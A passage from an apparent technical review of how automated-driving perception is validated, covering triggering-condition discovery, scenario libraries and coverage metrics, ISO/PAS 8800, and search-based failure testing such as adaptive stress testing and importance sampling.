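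Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement rather than accident data. The ratings for generalisation would be hard to improve at present, because ISO 26262 requires an estimate of how often a car meets the dangerous situation, and nobody can estimate that for "objects in unseen conditions" before finding out which conditions those are.

### Bosch's search for unexplained errors

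*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023), also from Bosch, describes a method for finding triggering conditions. The researchers studied a neural network that detects vehicles in lidar data, and looked for conditions that made it miss them. They wrote down everything the experts already believed about the misses, then looked for scenes that those beliefs failed to explain.

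The experts' beliefs go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Bosch's had seven variables: weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion (another object hides part of the vehicle), truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the field of view) and whether the lidar network missed the vehicle. Two experts drew the arrows to show which variables affect which. For example, weather affects road condition and illumination, these affect reflection, and reflection affects whether the lidar network misses the vehicle.

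A computer then fills in the tables by counting. For an outcome x under a combination of conditions u, the entry is

θ(x|u) = M(u, x) / M(u)

where M(u) is the number of training examples with those conditions and M(u, x) the number of these that also had the outcome. If the recordings contain 1,000 largely hidden vehicles with the same reflection and truncation, and the lidar network missed 600 of them, the entry for a miss is 0.6. The recordings came from four lidars on the roof of a car, mostly on European motorways. Adee and colleagues used 80 per cent of the data for counting and kept 20 per cent for testing.

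For each vehicle in the test data, the method looks up how probable the actual outcome was according to the tables. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of training examples with an outcome at least as improbable. A p-value of 0.05 or less marks the outcome as surprising. A miss of a fully visible vehicle on a dry road could qualify, and so could the detection of one that was almost entirely hidden. The method flags a scene S if surprising outcomes make up more than 5 per cent of the N(S) vehicles in it:

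N_surprising(S) > 0.05 · N(S)

In a scene with 20 vehicles, one surprising outcome is expected by chance, and the method flags the scene if there are two or more. On average it flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine one by one.

The experts reviewed 62 scenes flagged for their pattern of misses. They could name a possible cause in 33 scenes, and often several. They named dense traffic and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Eight times they suspected an error in the labels, in which case the lidar network may have been right. They found no explanation for the other 29 scenes and classed them as acceptable random occurrences.

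The team then tests each suggested variable by adding it to the diagram, recalculating the tables and counting the flagged scenes again. If the variable explains some of the surprises, fewer scenes should be flagged.

| Change to the diagram | Flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
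| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or city affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The comparison of motorway and city was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 examples from motorways and only 863 from cities.

Traffic density turned out to matter for an older finding too. Dense traffic hides more vehicles and also goes with more misses, so the plain miss rate for hidden vehicles mixes two effects. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis on the same case, separates them by averaging over the traffic densities t according to how often each occurs overall:

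P(miss | do(hidden)) = Σ P(miss | hidden, t) · P(t)

The "do" marks an estimate of the effect caused by hiding a vehicle. For one area around the car, the estimated probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle was 0.79 without the "do" and 0.95 with it. With a limit of 0.8, a developer relying on the 0.79 estimate would have wrongly accepted the system.

The method narrows thousands of scenes down to a few dozen, but an expert must still recognise and name the condition. That failed here in nearly half of the flagged scenes, some of which may contain a real triggering condition for which people have no word. A named condition also needs labels before anyone can test it. Adee and colleagues had no labels for cars on trailers, so they could not test that suggestion. The method also cannot find a condition that never occurs in the recordings.

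Accepting dense traffic as a triggering condition also leaves the cause of the misses unknown. Adee and colleagues concede that some unrecorded third factor may link the two. They tested the condition on the same recordings that had suggested it, so new recordings from other roads would provide a stronger test. A developer can still use the result without knowing what in those scenes disturbs the network, for example by collecting more data in dense traffic.

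### Two meanings of "corner case"

Engineers often call rare and difficult situations corner cases, and the usual definitions rely, like the Bosch method, on human description. One widely used scheme sorts them by level, from faulty pixels through unfamiliar objects and changes of weather or place to whole traffic scenarios, such as a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car. Schmidt and colleagues object that these lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the network has been trained on. They propose that a new sensor reading x with correct label y is a corner case if the training data D make it practically impossible:

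P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

Corner cases can be semantic, such as an unknown animal in an otherwise ordinary street, or covariate, where the whole image looks different but contains familiar things.

A foggy street is a corner case for every car under the human description, but under the data definition it is one only for a network whose training set lacked fog, and only until developers add foggy images. Similarly, one published scheme lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have sold Level 3 systems that work only in jams. The data definition, in turn, may leave out the pedestrian behind the car, because the network may have been trained on thousands of pedestrians and may detect this one as soon as she is visible. The car still needs to slow down before then.

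The data definition makes the search more practical because software can score every recorded image for unfamiliarity without anyone naming the condition. Schmidt and colleagues tested this with artificial fog. When they compared a clear image with a foggy one, the foggy image scored as more unfamiliar 68 per cent of the time in the lightest fog and 98.5 per cent in the heaviest. The light fog did little harm. The better of their two networks scored 75.8 for marking out roads, cars and people in light fog and 68.5 in heavy fog, so the unfamiliarity score was most reliable where the network performed worst.

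A network may handle an unfamiliar image safely and still fail on a familiar one. The training set for the car in the low-sun example might contain a few pedestrians in glare. The definition gives no threshold for "practically impossible", and adding these images could make such scenes count as familiar even if the network had not learned from them. ISO 21448 avoids this problem by defining a triggering condition by how the system reacts. Developers can use unfamiliarity to decide which recordings to examine first, but they still have to test how the car responds.

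### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to perception of any kind and gives little guidance on how to develop a network. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to vehicle components that use AI. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning among the standards they reviewed. Engineers still use the two older standards to analyze the hazards of the whole car, and they apply ISO/PAS 8800 once that work has assigned a safety requirement to an AI component.

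Some components are never analyzed for triggering conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception component decides whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go where they need to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis assigned this hazard no integrity level because the driver remains responsible. An ISO 21448 analysis found that the hazard could cause severe injuries and traced a possible cause to a flaw in what the network had learned. The paper argues that developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must examine such components too.

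The new specification defines a separate life cycle for data, in which developers analyse how gaps in a dataset could lead to unsafe behaviour, derive requirements for the dataset, build it, check it and maintain it after release. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that such requirements can cover the minimum number of distinct objects, how much other objects hide them, the distance recorded in each country, and the mix of weather and lighting. For the pedestrian in the pale coat, a requirement could specify several thousand images of people in different clothes against low sun, but developers would have to know that low sun is a problem before they could write it.

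ISO/PAS 8800 sets out how to turn a safety requirement for the system into performance requirements for the network. Developers define the range of inputs more precisely, limit the errors that matter for safety, and choose metrics and thresholds. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component, which is not the case for Level 3 systems. A limit of one injury per 10 million kilometres does not determine how many pedestrians a network may miss in a thousand frames, because that also depends on how long each miss lasts, what the other sensors detect and how the planner reacts.

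The results support an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the AI component is safe enough for its particular use. ISO states that it cannot give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Developers therefore have to justify their own targets, as they do under ISO 21448. They must also review the argument periodically while the cars are in use. The specification covers renewed validation and approval after retraining, which may change the component's weak spots. It deals mainly with machine learning in general, and ISO notes that it does not detail particular methods such as the deep neural networks used for perception.

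ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, the same preliminary form in which ISO 21448 first appeared. It remains in force, but ISO decided on 10 February 2026 to revise it. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, with more detailed ones for machine learning left to later parts.

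## Scenario libraries: how they are built and what they cover

Developers who suspect that low sun disturbs a perception network need tests for it that they can repeat on every new version of the software. They keep these tests in a scenario library, an organised collection that engineers use for testing in simulation, on a test track or on the road. A library also includes ordinary traffic, such as cars changing lanes or braking.

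### One cut-in at four levels of detail

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems for motorways, requires a test in which another car cuts in, but it describes the test only in words. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) points out that the regulation leaves the choice of numerical values to the manufacturer and the technical service, the organisation that tests the car for approval.

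Engineers convert a scenario described in words into numerical values in steps. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of description (functional, logical and concrete), because people discussing hazards need plain language and a simulator needs a value for every variable. Other researchers later added an abstract level between functional and logical.

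A functional scenario is written as a sentence, such as "On a motorway, a car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car." An abstract scenario expresses this as constraints that software can process. In this case, the constraints are that the road has at least two lanes, the other vehicle starts in a neighbouring lane, and it finishes ahead of the automated car in the same lane. *Scenario abstraction*, part of the OpenSCENARIO standard from the industry association ASAM, gives an example in which an emergency vehicle must cut in from the right, but software may select the road, the speeds and whether the vehicle is an ambulance or a fire engine.

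A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario gives it one value. Tenbrock and colleagues describe a cut-in with nine parameters. The ranges and values in this table are invented.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 5.6 to 16.7 m/s | 16.7 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 5.6 to 16.7 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| Distance between them at the start | Follows from other values | 26 m |
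| Side from which the other car comes | Left or right | Left |
| Its offset from the centre of its lane | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Gap when it begins to cut in | 5 to 50 m | 12 m |
| Distance it travels while changing lanes | 30 to 150 m | 45 m |
| Its final speed | 5.6 to 16.7 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| Its final offset in the new lane | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 0 m |

Tenbrock and colleagues start the simulation five seconds before the lane change, to give the system under test time to initialise. The gap closes at 2.8 metres per second, so the cars must start 12 + 5 × 2.8 = 26 metres apart. In an OpenSCENARIO file, each value takes up one line:

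`<ParameterDeclaration name="CutInGap" parameterType="double" value="12.0"/>`

The rest of the file describes the sequence of actions and stays the same for every cut-in. The lane change takes about 3.2 seconds, and if the automated car does not slow down, the gap shrinks to about 3 metres by the end. The file does not specify whether the automated car slows down, because the test is meant to find that out.

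BMW's *OSC ALKS scenarios* provides 15 concrete scenarios for Regulation 157 as files of this kind. Each comes with a second file of permitted variations, which turns it into a logical scenario.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) compares the logical and abstract levels. A computer can draw thousands of concrete scenarios from a logical one in seconds by picking values. For an abstract scenario, it has to find movements that satisfy all the constraints, which is much harder and, in some formal languages, not always possible. But a few constraints can cover a huge number of cases. If a vehicle can do one of two things at each of 20 moments, one short formula covers 2^20 sequences, more than a million, while a logical scenario has to encode every choice explicitly. Software can also find the cut-ins in recorded traffic by checking it against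 the constraints.

Setting the range of each scenario parameter independently can produce impossible cases. For example, a car driving at 5 kilometres per hour for two seconds travels 2.8 metres, so it cannot also cover 10 metres in that time. Menzel and colleagues allowed for conditions that link parameters, such as requiring an overtaking car to be faster than the one it overtakes. Neurohr and colleagues found that practitioners had largely ignored this option and that the XML version of OpenSCENARIO had not standardised it.

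### Six layers of a scene

The nine parameters of the cut-in describe only movement. For a fuller description, many engineers use a six-layer model. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a four-layer version that researchers in the German project PEGASUS adopted for motorways and expanded. Scholtes and colleagues adapted the model to cities in the follow-up project VVM.

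| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, curves, markings, permanent signs | Three lanes in a slight bend |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails, street lamps | A guardrail and a bridge |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings | Yellow lines from roadworks |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, loose objects | The two cars |
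| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy road | Low sun on a wet surface |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, radio messages, network coverage | The limit on an electronic speed sign |

The model separates things that people would normally describe together. A traffic light belongs to layer 1, but its current color belongs to layer 6. A tree is in layer 4 while it is falling and in layer 3 once it lies on the road. These fixed rules let two engineers classify the same situation the same way and compare scenarios one layer at a time.

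Scholtes and colleagues note that engineers can test planning software with only the road, signs and moving objects. Testing perception software also requires roadside structures and weather, since a bridge can cast a shadow and a wet road can reflect headlights. BMW's scenarios for Regulation 157 are mainly for testing planning, and BMW suggests adding light, rain or 3D models to test sensors.

### Where the scenarios come from

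Experts fill part of a library by working through lists of conditions. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues built a catalogue from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British taxonomy of driving conditions. They applied it to the emergency braking of a small robot vehicle with four lidars. For each condition, experts and developers discussed which part of the system it might disturb and rated the severity. Heavy fog, with visibility below 200 metres, could register on the lidar as an obstacle and make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The first round added only one condition at a time to make the cause of a problem easier to identify, so it would miss any problem that occurs only when fog and darkness are combined.

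Crash records add situations that have already hurt people. ASAM describes how engineers can define several concrete scenarios from one accident to understand its cause. For the Tempe crash, for example, they could vary the pedestrian's walking speed, the street lighting and the object she pushes. But most of these records describe crashes by human drivers, so they show where people fail. A human driver is unlikely to mistake a road sign for a vehicle, so few records will describe a crash with that cause.

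Recorded driving shows what ordinary traffic looks like. Tenbrock and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings from six sites on motorways around Cologne. It contains more than 16 hours of traffic, about 110,000 vehicles and 44,500 kilometres of driving. Human drivers do not notice the drone, so they behave normally. Software searched each vehicle's path for lane changes and braking. Regulation 157 originally limited the systems it covers to 60 kilometres per hour, so the team kept only scenarios that started below 70 kilometres per hour. This left 136 cut-ins and 38 cases in which the vehicle ahead braked.

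The recordings lack much of what the regulation requires. The hardest braking among the 38 cases was 3.3 metres per second squared, whereas the regulation specifies 6. The recordings contained no crossing pedestrians or accidents, and hardly any stationary vehicles blocking a lane. The conversion to simulation also lost some detail. During a cut-in, the simulated cars deviated sideways from their recorded paths by 0.40 metres on average, and they tended to change lanes slightly less aggressively than the real ones. More recording would fill some of these gaps, but pedestrians are so rare on motorways that recording one by drone would take a very long time.

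Generated scenarios can fill gaps with less effort. ASAM's language lets an engineer combine a cut-in with a person crossing the road and one of several further problems, such as a snowstorm or a mechanical failure. Tenbrock and colleagues write that a catalogue experts derive from a structured vocabulary can be more complete, but its scenarios may not resemble real traffic. An engineer cannot tell from the generated file alone how often such a combination occurs in real traffic, or whether it occurs at all.

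### Databases and standards

PEGASUS developed a database with a processing chain that turns recordings, crash data and simulator studies into test specifications. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International lists PEGASUS, Safety Pool in Britain, SAKURA in Japan, StreetWise in the Netherlands and ADScene in France as the most popular databases. Safety Pool contains more than a quarter of a million scenarios, according to the University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives*. This number is hard to interpret because a single logical scenario with six parameters and ten values for each yields a million concrete ones.

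The databases differ in format, so a developer cannot easily search them all. The European project SUNRISE developed a single access point for several of them. Its successor SYNERGIES, with EU funding of about 18.6 million euros, is extending this into a shared European "dataspace" with recorded and artificial scenarios.

ISO has published a series of standards on test scenarios. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) sets out a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, but only for motorways and similar limited-access roads. ISO 34503 covers how to describe the ODD, and ISO 34504 covers how to sort scenarios into categories. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) explains how to evaluate scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity, how to turn them into test cases with inputs, steps and expected results, and how to judge coverage.

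### Three ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure takes the attributes listed in the ODD and counts how many of their values appear in at least one test:

C_ODD = (values tested) / (values listed)

An ODD with four road types, five kinds of weather and three lighting conditions has 12 values. Five well-chosen scenarios can include every value, which gives 100 per cent coverage of individual values, but they cover only five of the 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. A car could pass one test in rain and another at night and still fail on a rainy night.

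A stricter measure counts combinations of parameter values. With n parameters and k values for each, there are

N = k^n

concrete scenarios. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10^10, or ten billion. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need about 3,200 years to run them all, and a thousand computers more than three years. Twenty values per parameter instead of ten would multiply the number of cases by 1,024. The cut-in is more manageable. Its starting distance follows from other values and the other car can come from only two sides, so ten values for each of the remaining seven parameters give 20 million cases. That is still more than six years on one computer, for a single type of situation in unchanging weather.

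Even a full grid has gaps between its points. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites an experiment by Mori and others in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained. Search algorithms can concentrate simulations on dangerous regions instead.

Testers can also choose to cover only every pair of values. For ten parameters with ten values each, this takes at least 100 tests, and a known mathematical construction does it with 121. But any three of the parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 tests miss at least 879 of them. The invented accident in the first section required a low sun, a pale coat and a pedestrian in the car's path, and a test set that covers all pairs could easily leave out that combination. Menzel and colleagues noted that such methods produce test cases systematically but give no way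 to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

A third measure compares the library with observed traffic. For each recorded scenario x, software finds the nearest test t in the library T, after scaling the parameters so that metres and metres per second are comparable:

d(x) = min ‖x − t‖ over all t in T

Coverage is then the share of recorded scenarios for which d(x) is below a chosen limit. This measure leaves out impossible combinations and shows where real traffic has no matching test, but it also misses any scenario absent from the recordings. A library could match all 38 braking cases from Cologne and still contain no test at the 6 metres per second squared in the regulation.

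A framework from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, uses two of these ideas. It checks datasets for completeness, meaning whether they contain all the conditions the car may meet, and for representativeness, meaning whether those conditions occur about as often as on the road (University of Warwick, *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework*, 2025). A car for London needs snow scenarios even if its makers did not design it to drive in snow, because it sometimes snows there. The two criteria can conflict, since a dataset that matches London's weather will contain very little snow. Developers can justify a shortfall with other evidence. Even full coverage by any of these measures would not give a failure rate.

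### Coverage weighted by risk

In August 2026, Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposed a method for deciding which recorded images to examine when there is time for only a few. Hüger works at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. The method divides a dataset into overlapping "slices", such as night scenes or pedestrians close to vehicles. A language model suggests slices and engineers review them. Each slice i then gets a weight:

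w_i ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is how bad a missed hazard could be, exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD, and detectability is how easily the system should cope with it. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, plus an optional term for uncertainty or poor image quality. Engineers examine the highest-scoring images and report which slices have too few images to support a conclusion.

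Hüger tested this on 1,000 street images and a small pedestrian detector. The detector missed a pedestrian in one of the risk slices in 34.0 per cent of 200 randomly chosen images, compared with 98.5 per cent of the 200 images with the highest scores.

Most of this gain comes from how Hüger counts failures. A missed pedestrian counts only if the image belongs to a risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. A random choice of 200 therefore contains about 73 eligible images on average, so random selection could hardly have scored much above 37 per cent. The detector was also very weak. It missed 95.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the random images, so failures were easy to find in almost any image with people in it. Hüger warns that the measure is not an unbiased estimate of performance and calls the experiment a proof of concept. A test with a stronger detector, whose failures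 are rare, would show more clearly how much the weights help.

The experiment also shows how a risk condition can drop out of a test set. Only three of the 1,000 images were in the glare slice, and none of them were among the 200 selected. This was partly because glare images were scarce and partly because of the weights. Glare had a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians, and the 249 images with small pedestrians were more than enough to fill all 200 places. Hüger suggests reserving places for each slice in future.

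The tags for small, partly hidden and crowded pedestrians came from the detector's own output. An image in which the detector missed every pedestrian therefore could not get any of these tags, and the method tends to overlook such images unless darkness, glare or blur puts them in another slice. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's weaknesses.

### What has no parameter

All these methods rely on conditions that somebody has named. For planning software that receives a list of objects, the parameters of a scenario describe most of the input. A camera network receives an image, which also depends on countless details outside the file. If s stands for the scenario's parameters and a for every other aspect of appearance, the network's output is

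y = f(R(s, a))

where R is the process that turns a scene into an image, through a real camera or a simulator. A test with one value of a shows what the network does with that image, and the library has no record of which other values of a would change the result.

Two cut-in tests with the same nine parameter values count as the same scenario in the library, even if the vehicles cutting in look very different. One might be a delivery van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors, and the other a tanker whose polished steel reflects the road behind it. The network might report a cyclist in the first test and an empty lane in the second. Video compression can also affect the network's output. If the test recordings are compressed and the network in the car receives uncompressed images, the tests contain fine blocky patterns that are absent on the road, and the network may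 respond to them. These effects are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the brittleness that Abrecht and colleagues describe.

Even a named condition loses detail when it is expressed as parameters. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023) define heavy snow at night as visibility of at most 500 metres, light below 1 lux, and road friction reduced by a factor of 0.8. These values are useful for calculating braking distances, but they do not describe flakes shining in the headlights or snow stuck to a stop sign, which may affect a neural network that processes camera images more.

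The choice of simulator matters too. Tenbrock and colleagues ran their scenarios in both esmini, which has basic graphics, and CARLA, which uses a video game engine. The cars moved in nearly the same way in both, so a planner would face nearly the same test, but a camera network would receive very different images.

One option is to test with recorded sensor data. Real camera images include the photograph on the van and the reflection on the tanker even if nobody anticipated them. The drone recordings from Cologne are unsuitable because they show traffic from above, but recordings from cars can be used. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes a way to extract scenarios from such recordings in terms of objects and their changing relations. An engineer can then retrieve every recorded cut-in with its original images, but cannot search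 for those with confusing reflections unless someone has labelled them. Recordings also do not respond to the software being tested. If the new software brakes earlier than the recording car did, the remaining images show the road from the wrong position.

Developers can also add parameters for appearance. OpenSCENARIO files can already specify a vehicle's colour and model, and a simulator could vary paint, dirt and the angle of the sun. This helps with any effect that someone has thought of, but it multiplies the number of combinations. Ten appearance parameters with ten values each would turn the 20 million cut-ins into 2 × 10^17. The results also depend on whether a network reacts to a simulated reflection as it would to a real one. According to the University of Warwick, current methods judge simulated images by how realistic they are and neglect how the network responds to them. One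 of its projects aims to use the network's outputs and learned features instead to measure how well simulated images match real ones.

The third reply is to keep collecting data from cars in use. They will meet vans and tankers that no engineer imagined, and each failure that somebody notices can become a new scenario. This is probably the best remedy for common problems, because a large fleet encounters them quickly. It works less well for rare ones, and Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues consider the number of real-world triggering conditions infinite. Collection also depends on recognising which of millions of images are worth keeping, and the unfamiliarity scores that Schmidt and colleagues tested can help.

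## Searching simulated driving for failures

Ten values for each parameter of a single cut-in gave 20 million concrete scenarios, most of which would be uneventful. A search algorithm runs far fewer simulations because it selects new scenarios based on earlier results.

### The search loop

The testers supply a range for each parameter, a simulator, and a score that measures how close a run came to harm. They set a limit on the score beyond which a run counts as a failure. The algorithm picks parameter values, simulates them, scores the runs, and proposes new values near those whose runs came closest to harm. It repeats this until time runs out.

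Two common scores are the smallest gap between the vehicles during the run and the time to collision, which the simple braking controller also used. In an invented example, an automated car drives at 16 metres per second when another car cuts in at a gap of g metres and then holds a lower speed. The automated car needs one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If c is the closing speed, the smallest gap is

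m = g − c − c²/8

because the car closes c metres while reacting and c²/8 metres while braking. A negative m means a collision. The algorithm does not have this formula and learns m only by running the simulation.

| Round | Test | Gap at cut-in | Other car's speed | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, random | 40 m | 14 m/s | 37.5 m |
| 1 | B, random | 20 m | 12 m/s | 14.0 m |
| 1 | C, random | 30 m | 6 m/s | 7.5 m |
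| 1 | D, random | 12 m | 14 m/s | 9.5 m |
| 2 | E, C with a smaller gap | 26 m | 6 m/s | 3.5 m |
| 2 | F, D with a slower car | 12 m | 11 m/s | 3.9 m |
| 2 | G, halfway between C and D | 21 m | 10 m/s | 10.5 m |
| 3 | H, E with a smaller gap | 22 m | 6 m/s | −0.5 m (collision) |
| 3 | I, F with a slower car | 12 m | 9 m/s | −1.1 m (collision) |

After the first round, the algorithm keeps C and D, which came closest to a collision, and varies them. Nine simulations produce two different collisions, one with a much slower car some way ahead and one with a slightly slower car close by.

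The choice of score affects what the search finds. At the moment of the cut-in, the time to collision is 3 seconds in test C, 5 in B and 6 in D. A search that used this score would have kept C and B and dropped D, the test that led to the second collision.

### Genetic search and surrogate models

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied a small genetic search to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Such a search keeps the most dangerous tests, combines them and changes them at random. Each test paired a driving task, such as turning right at a traffic light, with one other vehicle whose position, speed and manoeuvre the search could change. The score was a weighted sum of three averages over the run: the distance to the other vehicle, the distance from the centre of the lane, and the angle between the car and the lane. An average can hide a near miss, since a car that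 comes within a metre of another for one second may be far from it for the rest of the run.

The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours. At most 113 of these were collisions. In the others, the car stopped permanently or failed to complete a task, such as pulling over in an emergency. Kim and colleagues sorted all 520 by hand and traced them to 15 causes. In one case, the car missed its turn because it never changed lanes. The code allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were less than 3.8 metres apart (half the width of each 3.5-metre lane plus a 0.3-metre margin), but on this map they were 3.88 metres apart. The researchers corrected four of the 15 causes, and the failures from those four disappeared.

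They could do this because engineers can read Apollo's planning code. Another failure, a collision with a stopped vehicle, began in perception. The software detected the vehicle reliably only from about 20 metres away, which still left room to brake, but a part of the planner that favours a comfortable ride prevented full braking. Kim and colleagues explain the planner's contribution in detail but explain the late detection only as "instability" in the perception software.

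A simulation can take minutes, so many searches use a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the score from the parameters. Testers fit this model to earlier simulations. The search accepts predictions of a clear pass or a clear failure and runs the simulator only for the doubtful cases.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, took a different shortcut, using a simple, fast simulator and a detailed, slow one. They ran a few hundred scenarios in both and used the results to train a model to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. Their search, also genetic, used the simple simulator where the model predicted agreement with enough confidence and the detailed one otherwise. The table gives the average number of failures per run, over six runs of 2.5 to 6 hours. All of these failures also occurred in the detailed simulator.

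| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

A search can find many failures but few kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and checked how many groups each method covered. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate search found more than twice as many failures as the search in the detailed simulator, but covered only 11 per cent of the groups, compared with 60 per cent. SimFusion covered 94 per cent, though it also missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of pedestrian tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20 per cent failed in the detailed one.

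Near misses can also guide a search. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) predicted where the car might be a moment later, marked the runs in which it nearly failed, and tested small variations of those runs. This method found 128.7 per cent more failures than a random search and was 2.49 times as fast.

### Adaptive stress testing

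A search that looks only for danger tends to produce strange traffic, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road, stops and runs back. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely course of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

where s is the state of the simulated traffic at each step, a is a disturbance that the search chooses, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. A disturbance can be a pedestrian's sudden acceleration or an error in a sensor reading.

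Suppose a collision can happen in two ways, each in five steps. In the first, the pedestrian makes a dash with a probability of 0.001 and then takes four ordinary actions with a probability of 0.9 each, which gives 0.001 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.00066. In the second, she takes five slightly unusual actions with a probability of 0.1 each, which gives 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The first is about 66 times as likely, so adaptive stress testing should return it.

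*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats the search as a series of decisions and solves it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The algorithm controls the disturbances, earning a reward for reaching a failure and losing some of it for each improbable step. The method requires no knowledge of the tested system's internal workings, so it can be applied to an opaque network. Lee tested it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, searching for the most likely near misses in the air. An extended version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help developers compare a retrained network with the previous version.

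*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. It used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances, and found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by an older technique called Monte Carlo tree search, with less computation. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that the method tends to find collisions that no car could have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly. In the cut-in example, a car that pulls in 5 metres ahead at 6 metres per second would cause a collision even if the automated car reacted in half a second and braked twice as hard. When Corso and colleagues built knowledge about driving into the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

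Reinforcement learning can also discover a triggering condition. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020), an algorithm controlling a simulated environment learned to set a dense fog. The fog disabled the car's perception, and the car stopped mid-drive. The algorithm had no prior information that fog was a problem, but an engineer would probably have guessed it, and the simulator already had a setting for fog.

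### Importance sampling

The searches so far produce examples of failures. Their counts do not show how often the car would crash on the road, because the algorithm deliberately chose dangerous situations. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Testers draw each simulated drive x_i from a distribution q, in which danger is common, and weight the result by how much rarer the drive is in real traffic, which has the distribution P:

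P(crash) ≈ (1/n) · Σ P(crash | x_i) · P(x_i) / q(x_i)

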